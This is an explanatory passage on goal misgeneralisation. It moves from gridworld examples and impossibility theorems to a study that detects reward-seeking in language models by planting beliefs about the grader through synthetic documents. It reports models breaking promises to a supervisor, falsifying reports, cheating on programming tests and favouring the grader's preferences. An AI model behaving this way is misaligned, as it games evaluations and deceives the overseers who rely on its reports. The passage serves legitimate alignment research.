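Theorem 1 assumes that the observer knows what the agent values and can see it in the data, but in goal misgeneralisation what the agent values is in doubt. Bellot and colleagues also consider a medical system that has learned its own measure of health, Y*, instead of the outcome Y. They assume that when Y is 1, Y* is also 1 with probability at least 0.9, for both treatments and both levels of blood pressure. The worst cases are then −0.64 for B and −0.82 for A. If nothing links Y* to Y, both worst cases are −1.

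An unknown goal widens the range of possible behaviour because even the patients whose outcomes are known become less informative. B worked for all the patients who already had Z = 1, but the observer can infer little from this about the system's preference if the system may not care about that outcome. Each goal that fits the training data can also be combined with many possible beliefs about the new situation. The observer has to allow for every combination of goal and beliefs, including those that lead to decisions no agent with the intended goal would make.

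The assumed link between Y and Y* has to hold at the blood pressure the drug produces, not just on average over training. For the mouse, we would have to assume that reaching the cheese also satisfies whatever goal it has when the cheese is outside the corner, which is what the test is supposed to find out.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes a similar criticism of earlier results. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to every change in its environment must have learned how that environment works, but their proof assumes that the agent's utility function is given and fixed. Bellot and colleagues relax this assumption only for proxy goals that stay correlated with the actual goal when the environment changes, and an agent may have learned a goal that does not stay correlated.

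The same work defines three terms. A training environment is *ambiguous* between two utility functions if they have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. A utility function *substantially diverges* from the training utility if, on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for it scores very badly on the training utility. An agent *goal misgeneralises* if it is optimal for the training utility in training but, on new distributions, is optimal for another utility and scores very badly on the training one.

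The cheese and corner rewards meet the first two conditions. They have the same 70 best routes in the mouse's training level. If the mouse starts in the centre with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, every best route to the top-left corner leads away from the cheese. The second condition is stricter than the one Abdel Sadek and colleagues set for "possibly distinguishing" levels, where only one of the proxy's optimal policies has to do badly. It therefore excludes a level where walls cut off the corner but not the cheese. But it sets no numerical threshold for "very badly", whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the constant C.

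An impossibility result follows from these definitions. A training method may produce an agent that goal misgeneralises if the method could produce any agent that behaves optimally in training, and the environment is ambiguous between the training utility and one that substantially diverges from it. Like the similar theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the result shows that this failure is possible but not that it is likely.

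The main application is an AI system that answers questions. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect and makes no mistakes in training. A system trained on these labels may learn to report whether the code is correct, or to give the answer the engineer would give. The two policies differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer does make mistakes in training, and the system can learn the pattern they follow, every system that is optimal for the feedback reproduces the engineer's judgement.

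### Changing what a model believes is rewarded

In practice, a language model might pursue a proxy such as the engineer's judgement. During reinforcement learning, an automated program called a grader usually scores the model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to get a high score behaves just like one that tries to help users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, calls the first kind of model a reward-seeker. It distinguishes the two kinds by changing what the model believes the grader rewards.

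In a gridworld test, researchers move the cheese and the agent has to notice. Here, they keep the task the same and change a belief. For the short-sighted mouse, this would mean making it expect the cheese in the bottom-left corner without moving anything. The mouse would then change its route if it wants cheese, but not if it wants the top-left corner.

Højmark and colleagues instilled beliefs by training models further on synthetic documents, such as memos, style guides and news articles, written as if certain facts were true. Each set of about 4,600 documents described what one party prefers, but never showed an AI system acting on that preference. The parties were the grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European Union law, which served as a control. Most of the preferences were about programming style choices with no right answer, such as single or double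 quotation marks.

An agent that recognises a test may do what it thinks the tester will reward, so agents with different goals may behave the same way. This is why the grader's preference was not simply stated in the prompt.

Instilling one belief was not enough either. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law preferred a certain style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave two parties opposite preferences and made two copies of each model. In one copy, the grader prefers a feature f and the other party prefers its opposite. In the second copy, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

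gap = R(grader wants f, other party does not) − R(other party wants f, grader does not),

where R is how often the model's output has the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. A change that the documents cause in both copies, such as paying more attention to quotation marks, largely cancels out.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the measure on models with known goals. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, all three favoured the party they had been trained to please. The version trained to please the grader, for instance, favoured it over users by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training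 of that version and to the original model's preference for the grader. This is plausible, since training had moved the gap towards users, but it makes the size of a single gap hard to interpret, so comparisons between versions of a model are more reliable.

The main comparison used four checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers made 36 altered versions of each. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the three other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between those three parties changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply become better at learning from documents, those gaps should have grown too.

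In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it couldn't complete its programming task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
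|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 runs. The checkpoints differed similarly in a second task, where the model could falsify reports to avoid bad consequences. Someone who had watched only the copy that broke its promise 9% of the time might have concluded that the late checkpoint values honesty. The checkpoint's behaviour under the opposite belief is strong evidence against that conclusion.

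Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models it had trained to cheat on programming tests. This training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. None of the cheating methods these models had learned appeared in the documents, so the larger gaps suggest a more general tendency to satisfy graders.

Beliefs and goals are still hard to separate completely. In one transcript, the late o3 checkpoint used single quotation marks after recalling that the grader wanted them, but it didn't recall that the leadership wanted double ones. It may have followed the grader because of what it remembered, not what it valued. In another transcript, it recalled both parties' wishes about honesty and still broke its promise, which is better evidence about its goal. Højmark and colleagues chose both transcripts as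 illustrations, so they don't show how common either pattern is. The measure also can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another reason, such as avoiding modification.

The method depends on the model accepting the false documents. In a discussion of the forum post *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers thought the method might stop working on more capable models, which could notice that the documents don't fit with the rest of what they know. The researcher also thought developers could probably train even current models to detect such documents.

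### What carries over from a grid

Researchers testing larger systems can still, as in a gridworld, name rival hypotheses in advance, find a case where they predict different behaviour, and try the method on models whose goals are known. But larger systems mostly lack three features that make such tests conclusive in a small grid.

A researcher can test the mouse in all 576 novel states of the 5 by 5 grid. There are 10⁸⁰ possible texts of just 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, so a researcher can test a language model on only a tiny sample of them. This makes it harder to avoid Goodman's problem, in which different hypotheses agree on every tested case. Højmark and colleagues therefore limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, which were mostly short and simple. Longer tasks may give different results, partly because models recalled the instilled beliefs less reliably in more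 complex settings.

In a grid, the researcher can also compute the best behaviour under each hypothesis, down to the number of moves, but nobody can calculate what a perfect reward-seeker would write in answer to a programming problem. Højmark and colleagues avoided this calculation by choosing mostly features with no right answer, and they predicted only the direction of the change. A gap of zero could therefore mean either that the model does not aim to satisfy the grader or that the documents failed to change its behaviour for some other reason.

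The researcher can move the cheese without changing anything else, but changing one belief in a language model is much less precise. In the honesty experiment, both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promises less often than the original model, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty in general. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the altered models with the originals on unrelated tasks, so the alterations may have had other side effects.

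Gridworld experiments can show that a kind of failure is possible, but their numbers don't transfer to other systems. The share of distinguishing levels needed to prevent goal misgeneralisation varied even between mazes of the same size, so there is no reason to expect a threshold of 1% or 10% to hold for a language model.

The remedy may not transfer to a reward-seeker either. Adding levels with the cheese outside the corner works because a mouse that goes to the corner loses reward in those levels. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader loses no reward in any training task, including any the designer adds. Its regret under the training reward is therefore always zero, so training on high-regret levels would not single it out.
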